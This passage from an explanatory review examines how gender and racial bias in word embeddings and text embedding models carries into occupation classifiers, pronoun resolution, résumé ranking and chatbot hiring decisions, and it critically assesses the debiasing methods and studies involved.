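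Female-leaning and male-leaning words can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that on one axis, half the female-leaning words have the value −1 and half have 1, while every male-leaning word has 0. Both averages are 0, but a program can separate the groups perfectly by checking each word's distance from zero.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative about gender if a program uses it for ranking. If three women score −1, −1 and 2 and three men all score 0, the averages are equal, but a randomly chosen man outranks a randomly chosen woman two times out of three.

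The guarantee may also fail within a subgroup. Suppose female nurses score 1 and male nurses −1, while female surgeons score −1 and male surgeons 1. With equal numbers in each group, women and men both average 0, but anyone who looks only at nurses can tell each nurse's gender from the score. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this problem with their own method, and in their tests on biographies they trained each classifier on people from a single occupation.

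### Protection against nonlinear classifiers

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting gender without damaging the vectors, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain gender in encrypted form, which would be hard to find and therefore hard to remove.

Several teams have tried to remove gender from word vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that in some settings, nonlinear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender from GloVe vectors fell almost to chance. The researchers tested only certain classifiers, so a different one might still succeed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if the whole population of data meets certain conditions, which a developer with a limited sample may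 be unable to verify.

Stronger protection also tends to remove more useful information. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) removed the attribute gradually and measured how well the vectors still worked for their main task as they did so. The loss was smaller with vectors from more capable models, which apparently keep different kinds of information more separate.

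### Swapping genders in the training text

Another approach is to change the training text before creating the vectors. In the method that Hall Maudslay and colleagues build on, a program copies the text and swaps gendered words in the copy, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". Training on both versions should weaken the link between women and kitchens. The method does not require assuming where gender lies in the vectors.

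Names complicate the swap. Changing only the pronouns in a passage about Elizabeth would produce "Elizabeth … he". An earlier version of the method therefore left pronouns alone when they referred to a named person. But a sentence about Tom, a powerful executive, then had "he" in both the original and the copy, which could strengthen the stereotype.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped names. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from American records and paired names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. They made the swaps in a random half of the documents instead of adding a swapped copy of the whole text, which keeps word frequencies more natural.

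Swapping names reduced the clustering of stereotyped words by 58% on news text and 39% on Wikipedia, more than hard debiasing did. But a classifier could still recover the original gender bias of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia vectors. Hard debiasing usually did slightly better on association tests. In the news vectors, swapping only reduced the effect size for the link between male names and careers from 1.74 to 1.45.

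Swapping gendered words requires access to the training text and a complete retraining, so it cannot repair vectors that someone else has released. It also depends on word pairs, but some words, such as "uterus", have no counterpart, and pairing "manager" with the rare word "manageress" can reinforce the idea that managers are men. Like hard debiasing, swapping treats everyone as male or female. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) adds that hard debiasing and gender-neutral GloVe may not work in languages where nouns have grammatical gender.

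### Modern text embedding models

Removing gender from a modern text embedding model risks making its search results worse, and in some settings there may be little bias to remove. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) found that changing the gendered form of short English or Dutch queries left the same ten results at the top for every model tested. Some models consistently favoured one form in English, but by less than one place in the ranking.

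Linear erasure need not harm search. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied *LEACE* to modern document embeddings to remove the language or source of a text. The erasure never made the models worse at finding translations of a sentence, and it helped most when the unwanted attribute dominated the vectors, as language often does. Gender is probably a weaker signal in most documents, so removing it may help less, and these experiments do not show what harm it would do.

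In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) gave five search models documents that were identical except for male, female or neutral wording, and traced where the differences in relevance scores arose. The gender signal entered with the vectors for individual words. In most of the models, it then passed through a few components near the end of the network, which also matched words in the document to words in the query. Disabling any of these components to reduce gender bias could therefore make a model worse at finding relevant documents.

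Chen and colleagues then tried adding a "steering vector", the average difference between the model's internal values for male and female versions, to both the word vectors and the later components. In the word vectors, it shrank the score gaps whichever direction they used, so it may have worked partly by adding noise. In the later components, it moved the scores towards male or female documents as intended. They tested this on only 100 documents and did not measure whether search quality fell.

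*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) measured a drawback in systems that search for a document and pass it to a language model, which writes the answer. The questions, such as one asking for a famous athlete, could be answered correctly with a man or a woman. The bias score was the share of retrieved documents about women minus the share about men, so it ran from −1 to 1. GTE-base, a small embedding model, started at −0.52 on the validation data.

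The team fine-tuned the model to prefer documents about women, using 172 training questions. Adjusting only the last few layers, or blending the new model with the original, reversed the bias with minimal loss of accuracy on a small question-answering benchmark. Heavier training pushed the bias score as high as 1 and made the answers less accurate. The method teaches the model an opposite preference rather than removing gender from the vectors. The benchmark is also too narrow to show how the model would do on other searches.

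Kim and colleagues also found that a neutral embedding model was usually not the best choice. The language models preferred men even without a retrieved document, and the bias of the whole system followed roughly

system bias = s × embedding bias + language model bias

where s is how strongly the retrieved document influences the answer. If s is 0.8 and the language model's bias is −0.5, the embedding model needs a bias of about +0.6 to produce balanced answers.

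## From word vectors to occupation classifiers and résumé ranking

Removing gender from word vectors helps job applicants only if the gender in the vectors was affecting decisions about them. Much research on embeddings assumes that it was. But a program that uses word vectors usually also learns from its own training data, which can contain the same stereotypes. Researchers have tried to separate the effect of the vectors from the effect of the training data in programs that guess occupations, interpret pronouns and match résumés to jobs.

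### Guessing occupations from biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 short biographies from an archive of web pages. Each opened with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The team removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict from the remaining text which of 28 occupations the person had. The team inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

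"Bias in Bios" compared three occupation classifiers. The simplest recorded only which words a biography contained (a "bag of words") and used no word vectors. The second averaged the words' fastText vectors. The third was a neural network that took in the same vectors in order, one word at a time.

For each occupation, the team calculated the difference between women's and men's true positive rates:

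gap = P(classified as surgeon | woman surgeon) − P(classified as surgeon | man surgeon)

The gap tended to be negative in occupations with few women and positive in those with few men. The table shows how strongly the gap correlated with women's share of the occupation. The last column gives the share of predictions that changed when the team removed first names and swapped words such as "she" and "he".

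| Classifier | Correlation, gender words kept | Correlation, gender words removed | Guesses changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The correlation was almost as high without word vectors as with them. A classifier can learn from the biographies that "she" is rare among surgeons, so it can treat women and men differently even without biased vectors. The classifier that averaged word vectors was more sensitive to gender words than the one without vectors, but the neural network, which used the same vectors, was the least sensitive of the three.

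Some of the changed guesses followed stereotypes. Among the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier recognised only after the swap, it had previously labelled 14.7% as models. Among the male paralegals it recognised only after the swap, it had previously labelled 7.1% as attorneys.

Deleting first names and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the neural network could still guess gender correctly from the edited text 68.2% of the time. "Women", "husband" and "mother" were among the words it relied on most. Stereotypes may not explain all of the remaining gaps, because women and men in the same occupation may specialise in different things, and a classifier may find the less common specialities harder to recognise.

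One result does point to the word vectors. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network on the edited biographies, which didn't contain the word "she", then tested it on the originals. It gave "she" much more weight than a network trained on the full text did. They attribute this to the word vectors, which let a network treat a word missing from its training data like similar words that were included. The weights show which words the network used, but not how those words changed its predictions. Still, a company that deletes gender words from its training data should probably delete them from applicants' documents too.

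### How a gap can compound an imbalance

Suppose a recruiter contacts only the surgeons whom a classifier correctly identifies. If women make up a share p of all surgeons, and the true positive rates are T_w for women and T_m for men, women's share of those contacted is

p × T_w / [p × T_w + (1 − p) × T_m]

In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier correctly identified 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men as surgeons, so women made up 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.606), or 11.6%, of the surgeons it correctly identified. Women's share falls whenever their true positive rate is lower than men's. Because this tends to happen in occupations where women are a minority, the classifier makes existing imbalances worse.

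The effect grows if one classifier's output becomes the next one's candidate pool. Each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by T_w / T_m, which is 0.77 for surgeons. If the rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to 9.2% in the second round and 7.2% in the third. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds using the neural network's results. In their simulation, the gap widened as women's share fell, and the imbalances kept growing.

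The arithmetic for one round is correct, but the simulation is pessimistic. It assumes that nobody new enters the profession and that recruiters have no other way to find surgeons. It also leaves out people whom the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons. The classifiers guessed people's current occupations and no employer used them, so the study shows unequal accuracy, but the effect on hiring is an inference.

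The team also appeals to a moral duty not to add to the effects of past injustice. A classifier that finds fewer women surgeons because there have been few women surgeons would violate that duty if discrimination caused the original imbalance.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Papers on biased hiring software often mention a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project. Amazon had been building programs to review résumés since 2014, and its experimental tool rated applicants from one to five stars. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool after it showed bias against women* (2018) reports that the tool was trained on résumés submitted to the company over ten years.

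By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which may have referred to a women's college or organisation. Amazon edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. By early 2017 it had given up on the project because it could not be sure the tool would not find other ways to discriminate. Arab News, which carried the Reuters article under the same title, says in its summary that Amazon also gave up because the results were almost random.

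There is no public evidence that word embeddings caused the bias, or even that the tool used them. The tool could have been biased without them, because a program that only counts words can learn to penalise "women's" if the applicants it is trained to favour seldom used the word. The case is better evidence that training a program on a company's own records can make it discriminate.

### Pronouns in ambiguous sentences

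In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) came closer to separating the effect of the vectors from that of the training data. They studied programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to, which translation or summarising systems may need to do.

The WinoBias test has 3,160 sentences involving 40 occupations. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the reader has to know that patients are more likely to scream than nurses to tell that "she" is the farmer. A program that relies on stereotypes may link "she" to the nurse instead. Other sentences are easier because grammar alone shows whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The farmer met the nurse and then thanked her for the advice". Every sentence has one version with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun, so stereotypes help in half the cases and mislead in the other half.

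The team tested a leading neural system, then retrained it with two changes to reduce bias. They replaced its GloVe vectors with hard-debiased ones and added a copy of the training text with the genders swapped. They also replaced names with codes such as "E1" so that a man's name would not end up next to "she". The F1 scores on the harder sentences, out of 100, are below.

| Training | Answer fits the stereotype | Answer goes against it | Gap |
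|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Names coded | 73.5 | 51.2 | 22.3 |
| Names coded, debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 |
| Names coded, swapped text added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| Names coded, both repairs | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

(The paper gives the second gap as 21.3, but its scores differ by 22.3.)

With names coded, debiasing the vectors alone reduced the gap by 14.4 points, and swapping the text alone reduced it by 16.4. These reductions add up to more than the whole gap, so the effects of the two repairs must overlap. Debiasing the vectors after swapping the text removed only another 4.8 points, and swapping the text after debiasing the vectors removed another 6.8. Both the vectors and the training text contributed to the gap, and the text apparently contributed slightly more, but there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

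The repairs barely changed the system's average score on these sentences, which rose from 62.7 to 63.4. The score fell on sentences that matched the stereotype and rose on those that contradicted it.

Hard debiasing helped more here than one might expect, given that stereotyped words still cluster together afterwards. This is probably because a program that resolves pronouns has to connect an occupation with "he" or "she", and hard debiasing removes that association.

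Bias in this task did not require word vectors either. A rule-based system that did not use them had the largest gap of the three systems tested, at 39.2 points. Older systems of this type relied on counts of how often a phrase appeared as male or female in large collections of text.

WinoBias is deliberately difficult, so its gaps overstate how often stereotypes cause mistakes in ordinary text, which usually contains other clues about who a pronoun refers to. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in a standard test collection, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Rudinger and colleagues (2018) tested three public systems on sentences that differed only in the pronoun. They also found gender bias, and it followed the actual proportions of women and men in each occupation.

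### Whether association scores predict biased decisions

If biased vectors cause biased decisions, making the vectors more or less biased should do the same to the decisions. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this on hundreds of trained models.

The researchers altered the bias of word2vec and fastText vectors in two ways. Before training, they removed up to 5% of the text, choosing sentences that either fitted or contradicted stereotypes. After training, they moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. They measured the bias of each set of vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), then used the vectors to train a program that interprets pronouns or detects hate speech. They measured the program's bias as the difference between groups in precision (the share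 of its positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of true cases it finds).

| Task | Relationship between WEAT and the program's bias |
|---|---|
| English pronouns, word2vec | Moderate positive correlation |
| English pronouns, fastText | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | No overall correlation |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | No positive correlation |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | No overall correlation |

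In English hate speech detection, WEAT scores showed no overall correlation with gaps in recall, but the pattern differed by editing method. Lower scores went with smaller gaps when the team edited finished vectors, and with larger gaps when they edited the training text.

The choice of embedding method could reverse the direction of bias. Before any alteration, the English detector built on fastText was 10 points more precise for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while the one built on word2vec was 4 points less precise.

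The fastText results may be less predictable because the method builds each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. The vector for "childish" depends partly on "child", for example, so moving one word affects others that share its letters. Most modern language models also split words into pieces, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expect the link to be no clearer in them. They advise developers to test the finished program and to use WEAT only to study the views expressed in human writing.

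Their one clear success was word2vec on pronouns, where WEAT and the task both concern women, men and careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the programs' own tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech, so mismatched word lists can explain only part of the original result. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias, and a developer who relied on the score would have missed the gap.

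The same problem affects language models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of a model's internal gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in its decisions when earlier researchers calculated both from the same dataset. The paper calculated the measure from WinoBias instead, and the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025). A score can also fall for reasons other than reduced bias. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a survey in which debiasing methods that improved stereotype scores sometimes also changed how well the model handled language.

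### Repairing the language model or the task data

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the vectors fixed while training each program. Developers now more often fine-tune a whole language model, which can overwrite what it learned earlier. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested how much of the original model's bias survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 language model, to guess occupations from the biographies with gender words removed.

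Removing several gender directions from the model's vectors before fine-tuning reduced the model's tendency to associate occupations with "he" or "she", but hardly affected the classifier. Male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be classified correctly.

The team then skipped the original training and started from random numbers. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. The biographies alone were evidently enough to produce the pattern of gaps.

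A regression gave a similar result. In occupations where the share of biographies with "she" was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates was 6.5% higher. Reducing the language model's bias by as much as debiasing had reduced it for "nurse" was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Steed and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the easy solution these results suggest, barely changed the gaps. The proportion of women must therefore be a proxy for something else in the biographies, perhaps differences in how women and men describe the same work, which balancing the numbers does not change.

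The original training did matter in a second task, detecting abusive comments on Wikipedia. RoBERTa's classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Removing every comment that mentioned such identity terms from the fine-tuning data solved the problem only for models that had started from random weights. RoBERTa had presumably learned from the web that the word is used as an insult. The claim that bias comes mainly from the task's own data is well supported for the biographies, but it may not hold for other tasks.

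Earlier results were more encouraging for reducing bias in the language model itself. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trained a model to be less biased on one task, replaced its final layer, and trained it on another task without further steps to reduce bias. Some of the reduction in bias carried over. The tasks included predicting occupations from biographies. Such training can change how the model uses information throughout the network, which may be why it worked better than subtracting a few directions from the vectors.

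### Matching résumés to jobs

The task's own data has much less influence when résumés are ranked with a text embedding model. The program converts the job advertisement and each résumé into vectors and sorts the résumés by cosine similarity. There is no classifier in between, so any effect of a name on the vector directly affects the ranking. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes this method as representative of how modern candidate-matching systems rank applicants.

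In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models based on the language model Mistral-7B: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They used 554 real résumés and 571 job advertisements in nine occupations, from chief executives to schoolteachers.

The researchers put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. The first name came from one of four lists of 20 names, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each job advertisement, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity to it and checked whether each group was equally represented. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

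| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

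The last row shows that all three models favoured white men over Black men in all nine occupations. The preferences did not match the actual make-up of each occupation. Female names did best for engineers, sales workers and marketing managers, and only with GritLM. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat white and male as a default instead of applying stereotypes about particular jobs.

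The gender results seem inconsistent. Male names did better overall, but female names did better than male names among the Black names and slightly better among the white ones. This can happen because each comparison selects its top 10% from a different pool, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. A smaller problem is that the first row reports 8.6% of 27 tests, which is 2.3 tests and not a whole number.

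The percentages are shares of tests, so they do not measure how much a name lowers an applicant's chances. The paper describes more than three million comparisons, which matches about 40,000 résumé-advertisement pairs, each repeated with 80 names. Every résumé was therefore ranked against 79 copies of itself with other names, and a tiny change in cosine could decide which copies were selected. Real applicants also differ in experience, which would often outweigh the name. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) similarly objects that the method does not directly measure how changing a résumé affects the screening outcome, and proposes tracking changes in each résumé's rank instead.

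### Common names and rare names

The racial result depends on how common the names are. To match the two groups' shares of the American population, the main test used white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names as rare as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

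The rankings may therefore depend partly on how common a name is in text rather than on the race it suggests. An applicant with a rare name is ranked lower whatever the cause. If Black applicants' names are rarer in text, those applicants will be ranked lower more often, and the main test is the more realistic of the two. But the cause matters for fixing the bias, because removing a racial direction from the vectors might not remove the effect of rarity.

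How often a word appears is also a poor guide to how familiar it is as a first name. The white female names included "May" and "Hope", which are also ordinary English words, and the Black male names included "Jackson", which is more common as a surname.

Résumé length also mattered. When the researchers cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, entirely because female names were favored in more tests. A name presumably has less influence on the vector when it is one of a thousand words. An employer could remove names before ranking, but colleges, places and word choice can also suggest an applicant's race or gender.

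### Tests of embedding models in 2026

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, measured how much gender information remains in CVs without names and pronouns. They tested nine embedding models, from GloVe to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, on 24,000 artificial CVs. A classifier guessed gender correctly for 97% to 99.5% of the original CVs, depending on the embedding model. After explicit gender words were removed, its accuracy ranged from 74.5% with fastText to 80.2% with OpenAI's large model. A model that captures more of a text's meaning probably also captures more of its indirect clues to gender.

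A hiring program may be able to infer gender without using it to score candidates. To reduce the risk that it does use gender, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained a network to score candidates while penalising it for keeping information that revealed gender. This helped mainly on CVs that still contained names and pronouns, so they recommend it in addition to removing those words.

In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) shows how easily an audit of embedding models can mislead. Yadav, who works for the staffing company Randstad, tested six publicly released or specially fine-tuned models on the 2019 biographies. The bias score for each occupation was the average cosine similarity between women's and men's biographies, so a higher score meant less bias.

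The first analysis treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation, with up to 290 million pairs in one occupation. It gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of 0.0046 between two models. But each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so the true sample was far smaller. Yadav then compared one score per occupation instead, which left 28 observations.

On this corrected test, the E5-Base model scored 0.776, while two models trained to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs scored 0.599 and 0.585. The difference was highly significant, but it was unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav adjusted for the overall shape of the vector space. A lower score can mean that a model places all biographies further apart, whoever they describe. Also comparing women's biographies with each other would help distinguish this from bias. Yadav gives more weight to a second benchmark,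 on which the imitating models preferred stereotypical sentences in some categories, but neither benchmark ranks job candidates.

The 2026 finding that gendered wording in a hiring query hardly affects the search results is compatible with the résumé study, which changed the applicants' names but not the job advertisements.

### Chatbots and the people who follow their advice

Employers can also ask a chatbot whether to interview an applicant. When researchers test chatbots on this task, the results often run against the usual stereotype. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which tested thirteen models on matched résumés, only the old GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, and only it favoured men. Its approval rate was 1.92 percentage points higher for male names than for female ones. Claude 3 Haiku's was 5.80 points higher for female names. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gender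 gap. Developers may have overcorrected when training the later models not to discriminate against women and minorities, which would fit the finding that the race and gender gaps tend to go together.

Some models rate a résumé differently when it includes a name, whether male or female. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones. With either kind of name, one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate lower ratings, while a Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate higher ratings. Comparing only male names with female names would have missed both effects.

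These results do not show that embedding models have improved in the same way. Developers can train a chatbot to answer fairly, refuse or correct itself, but those training methods do not directly apply to an embedding model, which outputs only a vector. Nobody appears to have repeated the résumé study with the leading embedding models of 2026.

A person usually makes the final hiring decision, but that may not provide much protection against a biased ranking. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Kyra Wilson, lead author on the résumé study, and colleagues. The 528 participants chose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, their choices showed little racial bias, according to the university. With recommendations, they largely favored whichever group the system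 preferred, and when its bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the system's. The researchers set the system's bias themselves, so the experiment shows how people might respond to a skewed ranking but doesn't measure bias in the rankings real embedding models produce.
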